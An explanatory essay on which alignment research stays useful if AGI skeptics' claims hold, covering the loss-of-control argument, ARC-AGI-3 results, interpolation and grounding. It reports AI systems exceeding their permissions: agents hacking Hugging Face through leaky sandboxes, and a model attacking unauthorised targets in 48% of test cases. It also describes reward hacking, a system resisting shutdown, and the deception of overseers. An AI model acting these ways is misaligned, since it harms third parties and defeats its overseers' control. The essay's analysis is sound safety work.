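# Which alignment work stays valuable if the strongest arguments of AGI skeptics are correct

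## What do AGI skeptics claim, and why would it matter for alignment work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do nearly every cognitive task at least as well as capable people. AGI skeptics think some limit will keep today's AI, or in some versions any foreseeable AI, from reaching that level. This matters for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, because much of the field grew out of the worry that people might build AGI more capable than themselves and then fail to control it. If AGI is not coming, some alignment work addresses a problem that will not arise. Much of it may still be useful, since plenty can go wrong with systems that fall well short of general intelligence.

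Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Its training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each occurred. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that works in a loop, sometimes for hours. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step. Much of the skeptics' doubt concerns how models and agents handle cases unlike those in their training distribution.

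People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) concluded that Astra was "proto-AGI", a major advance that had not yet shown robust human-level ability across the full range of real life. The disagreement is partly about what Astra can do and partly about what "AGI" means.

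### Three positions under one name

The most sweeping skeptical claim is that AI has a limit that would hold for any system built in the coming decades, whatever its design. Roger Penrose defended a famous version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), arguing that no computation can reproduce human understanding. Today's best-known skeptics do not go that far. Nor, it seems, do researchers who think that intelligence depends on having a body. A chapter of AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of the field, argues that an agent cannot learn common sense from text or video alone and has to learn it by acting in the world. Yet the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle, so far, to embodied agents that match or surpass people.

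A more common position is that only the present method has a limit. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet all expect progress from other designs. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" instead, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that join neural networks to explicit symbols. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, blamed OpenAI for a rush into language models that he said set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. His complaint implies that he expects AGI to arrive eventually.

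Critics give largely the same reasons for believing that AI has a lasting limit as for believing that only the present method is limited. They object that models only interpolate, meaning they answer new cases by blending patterns seen in training; that models' words lack grounding, a connection to the things the words stand for; or that models cannot combine steps reliably. Whether such an objection supports a permanent limit or a temporary one depends on whether some other design could overcome it.

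Claims about the present method can also go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, places a model in small game worlds without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which a model may carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares this with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He felt vindicated because Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of the game worlds, which is close to what he had been asking for. He added that success on the test does not prove AGI and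 that the key question is how robust the new ability is.

Astra, a language model that builds symbolic world models, could be classed as a new design or as an extension of the old one. If it is a new design, the skeptics were right about the old one's limit, but we can no longer rely on that limit for safety. If it is an extension, they misjudged where the limit was. The classification hardly matters for risk, which depends on what the system can do and how reliably it does it.

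Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they expect the transformative effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a new method changes society only after someone builds applications on it, people and firms adopt them, and institutions reorganize around them. Different obstacles slow each stage. AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours of play against itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades to go through a comparable loop of trial and improvement, because mistakes on real roads hurt people. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity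 figures, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned the whole layout of their factories.

The thesis does not depend on the usage figures, which are now old. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the pair wrote that no one should doubt their view because of a breakthrough announced tomorrow, or adopt it because of a disappointing product. They reject the label "AI skeptics". They also point out that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other.

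A hospital that wants to use a new AI model has to test it, fit it into its routines and satisfy a regulator, which takes years, while a criminal can skip all of these steps. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence of when AI's benefits will arrive than of when its harms will, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety has to rest on the strength of society's defences. They also leave military AI out of their analysis entirely, which is a major omission.

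### How widely researchers share the doubts

In the AAAI's survey of researchers, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, a figure often cited in this debate. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives this as a share of the 475 people surveyed. The number who answered the question may be smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on embodied AI. Two thirds of the 475 gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory, so the people who build the largest models were a minority.

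The question was about *current* approaches, so the 76% endorsed a limit of the present method and took no position on whether future methods would share it. Another result in AAAI suggests that many respondents want a different method. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so no respondent had seen Astra or the open mathematical conjectures that AI settled in 2026. The 76% figure reflects what researchers believed before these developments, and it would be a mistake to quote it as current opinion.

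Researchers' worries are a separate matter from their expectations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked respondents to name their single greatest worry. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, against 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. The invitations went out in June and July 2024, so this evidence is also old, and only 4,260 usable responses came from 99,516 invitations, so those who replied may not be typical. The question also doesn't measure how many people would rank a given worry second. Still, the results suggest that many researchers already think about harm in terms that do not involve AGI. One respondent dismissed the rogue superintelligence seen in films and feared what people would do with much stupider AI.

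### The loss-of-control argument

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that we should expect machines more capable than us to take control. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety sets out the modern reasoning, which comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems become generally capable, equal or superior to people at nearly every cognitive task.
2. They pursue goals over long periods and choose their own intermediate steps.
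3. Their goals differ from ours, because people are bad at specifying what they want. The AAAI panel calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got what he asked for.
4. People cannot stop them. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system has reason to resist correction.

If all four hold, people lose control, perhaps permanently. The probability of catastrophe by this route is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3), so a skeptic only has to show that one factor is close to zero to show that the overall probability is too.

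A lasting limit rules out premise 1 for decades, while a limit of current methods rules it out only for systems built with those methods, so the protection ends once a better design works. The objection that models cannot reliably combine steps also affects premise 2, because a plan that runs for months is a very long chain of steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant much of premise 1, though they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. They focus their objections on premise 4. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that rising capability leads to loss of control only by way of power. On their account, people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power and hope to make an all-powerful system benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit AI systems' power through audits, monitoring,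 strict limits on what each system may access, and automatic shut-offs. They also expect systems with bad goals to reveal themselves early. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. The obvious reply is that a capable enough system would behave well until it was put in charge. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers already test for it. The two camps mainly disagree about whether those tests will keep working as models improve.

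LeCun also relies on premise 4. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His reason cannot be only that language models are weak, since he is trying to build a more capable successor to them. He also considers the recent incidents with runaway agents "totally preventable" through better oversight and system design.

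Premise 1 is stronger than the conclusion requires. A system that could not drive a car or run a kitchen might still be better at breaking into computers than the people who guard them. To argue that a limit on AI reduces the danger, a skeptic therefore has to say which abilities AI will continue to lack and show that a dangerous system would need them.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

If premise 1 is false, this whole route to catastrophe no longer applies. Narayanan and Kapoor's classification of risks is useful for working out which risks remain, even to people who reject the rest of their essay.

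In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the system helps. For example, a fraudster has a model write phishing emails, which the model cannot distinguish from marketing. In an accident, nobody means any harm, but the system fails at its job. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which indicated that someone had already spotted the infection. In misalignment, the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not capture what people wanted. A program meant to win a boat race instead learned to circle one spot, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the course.

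None of these examples needs AGI, and the sepsis tool is not even a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor also list arms races and broad social harms such as job losses and concentrated power. These social harms can occur even when systems work as intended.

Only catastrophic misalignment depends on the four premises. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. Measurement can't resolve the chance of nuclear war in the same way. Calling misalignment speculative doesn't make research on it pointless, because someone has to make the observations that could settle whether the risk is real.

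Some real cases fit more than one category. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reported LeCun's explanation that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked, and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were leaky. The leak is an accident, but an agent that does something its developer never wanted by following its instructions is misaligned under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. LeCun offers his explanation as a reason not to worry, but both problems would still need fixing. Marcus, a longtime skeptic of language models, wants outside pressure on the companies to fix such problems. He said in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that self-regulation is not enough.

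### Supposing a claim true

To work out what a skeptical claim would mean for research, we can assume it is true, without weakening it, and rule out every risk that could arise only if it were false. We can then ask which research would reduce the remaining risks, and whether it would do so better than a cheaper remedy such as an ordinary security fix.

One can suppose a claim is true without endorsing it. Someone who expects AGI within three years can do this to learn which projects would stay valuable if that forecast is wrong, and a committed skeptic can do it to see which work is still worth funding. The exercise estimates how valuable a piece of research would be if the claim is true, but not how likely the claim is to be true.

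Any skeptical claim we assume to be true must be consistent with what AI has already done. A version of "models cannot handle anything new" that rules out Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is false. Any limit we assume must therefore lie above the abilities of the systems of December 2026. However strong the claim, those systems can still help fraudsters or make mistakes in hospitals.

Even if AI has a lasting limit and no machine will ever match a good doctor across the board, the sepsis tool still misses two thirds of its cases. An audit that traced its predictions back to the antibiotics prescription would be just as valuable, and so would a trial in a few hospitals before general release. A method for getting a superintelligent system to accept being switched off would have no use unless it also worked on the far weaker agents that companies already run.

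## What follows if models can only interpolate?

"Interpolate" has an exact meaning in geometry, and today's models do more than interpolate in that sense. Skeptics usually mean something looser, so we have to work out what they are claiming before we ask what follows if they are right.

### Hulls, surfaces and stored patterns

Each training example is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N contains every weighted average of them, that is, every point

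x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. On a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when it answers for a point inside the hull and extrapolates when it answers for a point outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that models almost never interpolate, in the sense of predicting at points inside the convex hull of their training data. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. That threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ at 200.

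Real images behaved the same way. The three researchers examined a trained network's internal representations of pictures, which are lists of 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers at random, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for the photographs in the ImageNet collection and zero for another set of small photographs. These networks classify new pictures well, so the claim that models only work inside the hull is false. LeCun's own criticism of language models evidently doesn't depend on that claim.

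A model can still interpolate in other senses of the word when new points fall outside the hull of its training data. For example, no point on a circle lies inside the hull of other points on it, because the hull's straight edges cut across the inside of the curve. Yet a new point on the circle sits between two old neighbours, and a model that had learned the curve could place it easily. Balestriero and colleagues tested a similar case, with data from a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. Keeping new points inside the hull still required exponentially more data as the number of dimensions increased.

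A model can extrapolate every time by the hull definition while only filling gaps along a curved surface fitted to its data. People also call this interpolation, meaning that the model does well on cases near the learned surface, between examples it has seen, and badly elsewhere. The hull theorem concerns straight-line mixtures, so it can't be used to determine whether a new case is near a curved surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives an intuition for why the hull is a poor guide. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a shape lies close to its boundary, so a new sample usually lands just outside the hull of the earlier ones, even when it comes from the same source.

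When critics say that language models can only interpolate, most seem to mean that the models can only recombine pieces of their training data, such as turns of phrase, proof techniques and programming idioms. This claim doesn't involve geometry, so the hull theorem is irrelevant here too. But nearly everything counts as recombination, since every novel recombines known words and every proof recombines known rules of inference. The claim is informative only if its defender specifies how large the pieces are, or which combinations a model cannot reach.

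### Chollet's measure

Chollet avoided this vagueness by measuring how fast a system learns instead of what it can already do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) summarizes his 2019 proposal, which defines general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at any single task, so skill alone is weak evidence of generality. On this view, AGI is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This standard is stricter than matching people at most tasks because it also counts how efficiently the system learns.

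By Chollet's measure, a system that only interpolates should need many examples of a task before it does well, and it should fail the first time it tries a new kind of task. The foundation holds that plain language models fit this description. As of March 2026 they still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test in which a solver infers a rule from a handful of coloured grids. Models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, did not fit it. The foundation built its tests to expose interpolation, but it had therefore given up the broadest version of the claim before Astra appeared.

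A narrower view is that reasoning models can automate a domain when the underlying model already knows it well and something gives the model exact feedback on whether its answers are right. People can reason in domains they barely know, so on this view a gap between people and models would remain.

A model can also score highly by interpolating. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles like those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model will then have trained on something similar to almost any puzzle in the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or design. When its staff were checking Google's Gemini 3, they gave the model grids of plain integers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still correctly named the colours that ARC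 assigns to those integers.

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to close this loophole with unexplained game worlds. The games are turn-based and run on a 64-by-64 grid, and the designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They tested pairs of games for similarity, and treated two as too alike if a single program could solve both and was much shorter than two separate solutions. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

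### The ARC-AGI-3 record

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a strong human tester playing the game for the first time. For each level, it is (human actions ÷ model actions)², with a cap, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level makes up one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions, so a model that finishes a level just before the cutoff still earns roughly 4% of that level's score. A total below 1% therefore means the model rarely got past the opening levels.

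*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI when the benchmark launched on March 25, 2026. The best result in the accompanying paper was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's newer model, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The year's final results, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), came out on December 4.

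| Reported in 2026 | Model | Official or standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. A harness is the software that shows a model each game screen and passes its move back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had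 to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the easier public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The provider adapter works on the same principle. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the 99.9% score to the adapter and reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. She is right that nobody should compare one model's adapter score with another's standard score. But her title goes too far, because harnesses can help in very different ways.

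Some harnesses supply strategy. In one test, a harness that Duke researchers had hand-built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the researchers. The provider adapter supplies memory but contains no knowledge of the games. Chollet made the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report the settings and the cost.

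ARC Prize's breakdown of Astra's results supports the same conclusion. Under the standard harness, increasing the model's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the same change made almost no difference, and every setting from medium upwards scored above 98%. Most of the extra reasoning under the standard harness seems to have gone into rebuilding what the model had already worked out and lost. A human player who forgot every thought between moves would also do badly, and we would not conclude that people can't learn new games.

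The 7.8% result in July was low partly because a setting was missing, so it didn't show the most that language models could do. Safety testers face the same problem, because a weak harness makes a model look less capable than it will be when someone sets it up well.

A skeptic could still reply that developers trained on home-made games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3. They had time to do so between March and September, and the foundation names this danger in its own paper. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's training for outsiders to rule it out. Marcus complained in September that we know little about how the system works, and said this made him less sure of its abilities, its limits and any new risks it might bring. But training on similar games would not fully explain Astra's results. The private games differ from one another by design, and ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer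 actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Even if Astra can only interpolate, it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people.

### Right predictions from the wrong rule

Earlier models failed ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays along with the models' written reasoning. Often a model correctly identified what one action did but missed the rule that governed the game. In other cases it mistook the new game for a familiar one.

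*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, gives a cleaner example. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it accurately predicted the planets' next positions. Then they adapted it to predict the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, since the law determines both the orbits and the forces. But the predicted forces did not follow the law, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

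The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having found the underlying rule, so accurate prediction is poor evidence that it has found one. A set of shortcuts for continuing orbits can match Newton's law on orbits like those in the data, but the law also covers tides, moons and spacecraft. Checking predictions on familiar orbits wouldn't distinguish the two. However, this was a specialized network trained only on orbits, so the result doesn't show that a general model can't find such a law. Astra's written rules for the game worlds suggest that a general model sometimes can.

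### What the Riemann proof did to the claim

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team cited this proof alongside OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. The team thinks the proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, exploring and remembering.

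A skeptic can object that a mathematician guided the work, and the proof doesn't settle whether Claude could have done it alone. But guidance can't account for the proof itself, because mathematicians had guided one another on this problem for more than 160 years without finding it. The objection also offers little reassurance about harm, because a person with bad intentions would guide the model too.

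A better objection is that mathematics is an especially favorable kind of task for these models. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and their subject has an enormous written record, so it meets both conditions the ARC Prize Foundation set out in the spring. Marcus likewise expected in September that Astra would perform best where its answers could be verified. If so, the proof fits the skeptics' narrower claim, and we could infer little from success in mathematics about performance in medicine, diplomacy or running a company, where feedback is late, noisy or absent.

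Bernhard Riemann posed the question, and his successors built the concepts around it. The ARC Prize team now uses the term "invention gap" for the difference between working through a problem that somebody has already formalized and coming up with a new idea. It plans to target that gap with its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a more dramatic test of invention, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The date is a good choice because Einstein had already linked gravity to acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, but nobody had combined the two into a theory of gravity.

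Both outcomes would be harder to interpret than they seem. If the model succeeded, a defender of the recombination claim could point out that all the pieces existed by 1911. If it failed, the cause might be a shortage of text, since the surviving writing from before 1911 is a small fraction of the amount today's models learn from. The experimenters would also have to keep later material out of the training data and avoid hinting at the answer, which is easy to do when they already know it. Still, a success would be hard to reconcile with any limit that a skeptic would want to defend.

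People can no longer infer from "it only recombines" that a model could never produce anything experts lacked, because the Riemann proof, like any proof, is a recombination of permitted steps, and nobody had found it before.

### Competence relative to a distribution

One version of the objection still holds despite all of this. A system's competence is relative to its training distribution, and the user gets no warning when it fails outside that distribution. Good results on new games and old conjectures extend the range in which systems are competent, but that range still has limits. This version of the objection holds whether the system fits surfaces or recombines patterns.

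If a model always fails on one type of case and gets every other case right, its accuracy is 1 − p, where p is that type's share of cases. If the type turns up once in a thousand cases in testing, the model scores 99.9%. Where the type makes up a fifth of cases, the same model's accuracy falls to 80%. No amount of extra testing on the original mix would have revealed the size of the drop. Users get no warning either, because the wrong answers can be just as fluent as the right ones. They can't safely rely on the model's stated confidence, because the model learned to produce that from the same data.

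Failures are less likely to go unnoticed where feedback is fast. A model playing an ARC game gets feedback after each move and can correct itself, and when a program doesn't run, the failure is obvious at once. A wrong prognosis may not be discovered for years. If this version of the claim is right, silent failures should be concentrated in work where feedback is slow or missing, which includes much of what hospitals, courts and governments do.

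If models can only interpolate, some of the risk described under the loss-of-control argument disappears. In the most alarming scenarios, an AI system defeats its overseers by means nobody has thought of, such as a weapon based on unknown physics or a form of persuasion that works on everyone. Such strategies lie far outside any training distribution, and nobody can rehearse them with reliable feedback. Defenders could therefore prepare for known kinds of attack with some confidence that the list was nearly complete.

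If models can only interpolate, that is reassuring about their discovering new principles but not about their combining known ones, and it is least reassuring where results can be checked quickly. Hacking is an example, because an attacker finds out within seconds whether an attack worked, and the internet is full of descriptions of earlier attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. An intruder can empty a bank account by chaining together five familiar weaknesses. Deceiving an overseer needs no new idea either, since people have long written about how to deceive one another.

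Silent failure also remains a problem, for good behaviour as much as for skill. Models learn to stay within their instructions from examples, as they learn everything else. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the scope it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, attacked targets it had no permission to attack in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement on the test, but if models are competent only in the kinds of situations they were trained on, it is evidence only about situations resembling the test, and Astra's users will put it in others. Alignment researchers would still need tests that differ in kind from the training cases, methods for detecting when a system faces an unfamiliar situation, and interpretability work that could distinguish a learned rule from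 a memorized list of cases.

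## What follows if models' words are not connected to the world?

The claim that models lack grounding rests largely on three thought experiments, from 1980, 1990 and 2020. In each, someone uses words skilfully without access to what they stand for. The experiments support different conclusions, only one of which is relevant to which risks exist.

### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching some characters with others by their shapes. People outside pass in a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and then ask whether the man ate it. Searle follows the rules and passes back the characters for "no". If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his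 answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

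Some critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. He answered that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. A better reply is that the running program might create a mind distinct from his. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer would not describe Searle, so his ignorance doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands. Other critics would put the computer in a robot with a camera and legs. Searle replied that some of the characters he receives could come from the camera, and some he sends out could move the legs, without his knowing it.

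Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines. He denied only that a program is enough by itself to produce thought. If he was right, that holds for every future program too. But it doesn't limit how well a program can perform, since his Chinese room thought experiment assumed that the program's answers were as good as a native speaker's.

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) replaced Searle's Chinese room with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Learning Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone would be very hard, though code-breakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. Someone learning a first language this way would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another. Harnad proposed that a system could avoid this by learning from its senses to recognize horses and stripes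 and attaching names to them. It could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for the sensory part, so the limit he described applies to systems whose symbols are connected only to other symbols.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. Those intentions concern things outside language. They argue that a model cannot learn this relation from its training data, which contain only the expressions.

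In Bender and Koller's example, two castaways on separate islands chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one castaway's replies, then cuts the cable and takes his place. The octopus manages small talk, and when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, its reply of "Cool idea, great job!" satisfies her. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

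Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose the system. Their test no longer does, because a 2026 chatbot can give sensible advice about using sticks to fend off a bear. The octopus in their thought experiment had seen only two people's messages, whereas chatbots learn from web text that includes many bear-safety leaflets. Today's chatbots also fall outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model, since developers train them on images, human ratings and the results of actions as well as on strings. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for systems that also process pictures and tool commands.

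A narrower version of the argument still holds. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a formal result by Merrill and colleagues that a learner can imitate meaning from the assertions in a text if, roughly, each expression means the same thing wherever it occurs. English doesn't meet this condition, because the meaning of expressions like "here" and "the red one" depends on the situation.

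### Can a model inherit its connection to things?

People who have never been near enriched uranium can still talk about it because their words connect to it through other people's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models' words can connect to the world in the same way. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. It must carry information about the thing, however indirectly, and it must exist because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Training on text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. Training feedback can meet the second because rewarding accurate answers preserves the internal states that track the facts. On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things, and adding one wouldn't be enough.

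How well a model meets the second condition depends on what the feedback tracks. If a computer checks whether a program runs, training favours states that track whether programs run. If a human rater scores an answer about a rare disease without being able to check it, training favours whatever sounds right to the rater. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, a model could therefore be well grounded in programming and poorly grounded in medicine. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that this connection to the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but denies that they have solved the problem.

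Another reply is that most meaning never depended on a connection to the world. Borchmann (2025) argues in *Language Models Model Language* that a model can use "justice" correctly just by mastering the word's relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. Some evidence suggests that relations between words mirror the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a comparison of 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. Linear maps could translate between the two kinds of representation, and the match improved as models grew. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is enough for words to refer to things, because one can find a structural match between almost any two collections of things by looking hard enough.

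Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models sidestep the grounding problem without solving it. People who had seen snow wrote "snow is white", a model recombines their sentences, and human readers interpret the result. Replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Floridi and colleagues add that even if some internal state tracks snow, it does so only because the writers' words were already connected to snow. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar chain, from things to human practice to language to a model's internal numbers, but allows that the result may be a derivative kind of reference. All of them agree that the connection runs through people. They disagree about whether an inherited connection counts as reference, which experiments on a model's behaviour are unlikely to settle.

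### Two forms of the claim

People use "models lack grounding" to make two different claims. The semantic claim is that models don't mean anything by what they write, which predicts no difference in behaviour. The behavioural claim predicts that models will fail where text is a poor guide to the world.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. A thief posing as a supplier emails new bank details, and the agent sends $80,000 to the thief's account. The company has lost the money even if Searle is right and the agent had no idea what money is. Likewise, an agent that runs a command deleting a hospital's files does the same damage whether or not it understands the command. In Searle's own robot example, he unknowingly controls the robot's legs, which could knock somebody over.

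The semantic form of the argument can't rule out any harm of this kind, because it doesn't change how the system behaves. Only the behavioural form can change which risks exist. The semantic form may still matter for whom we blame, or for whether a machine can itself be wronged.

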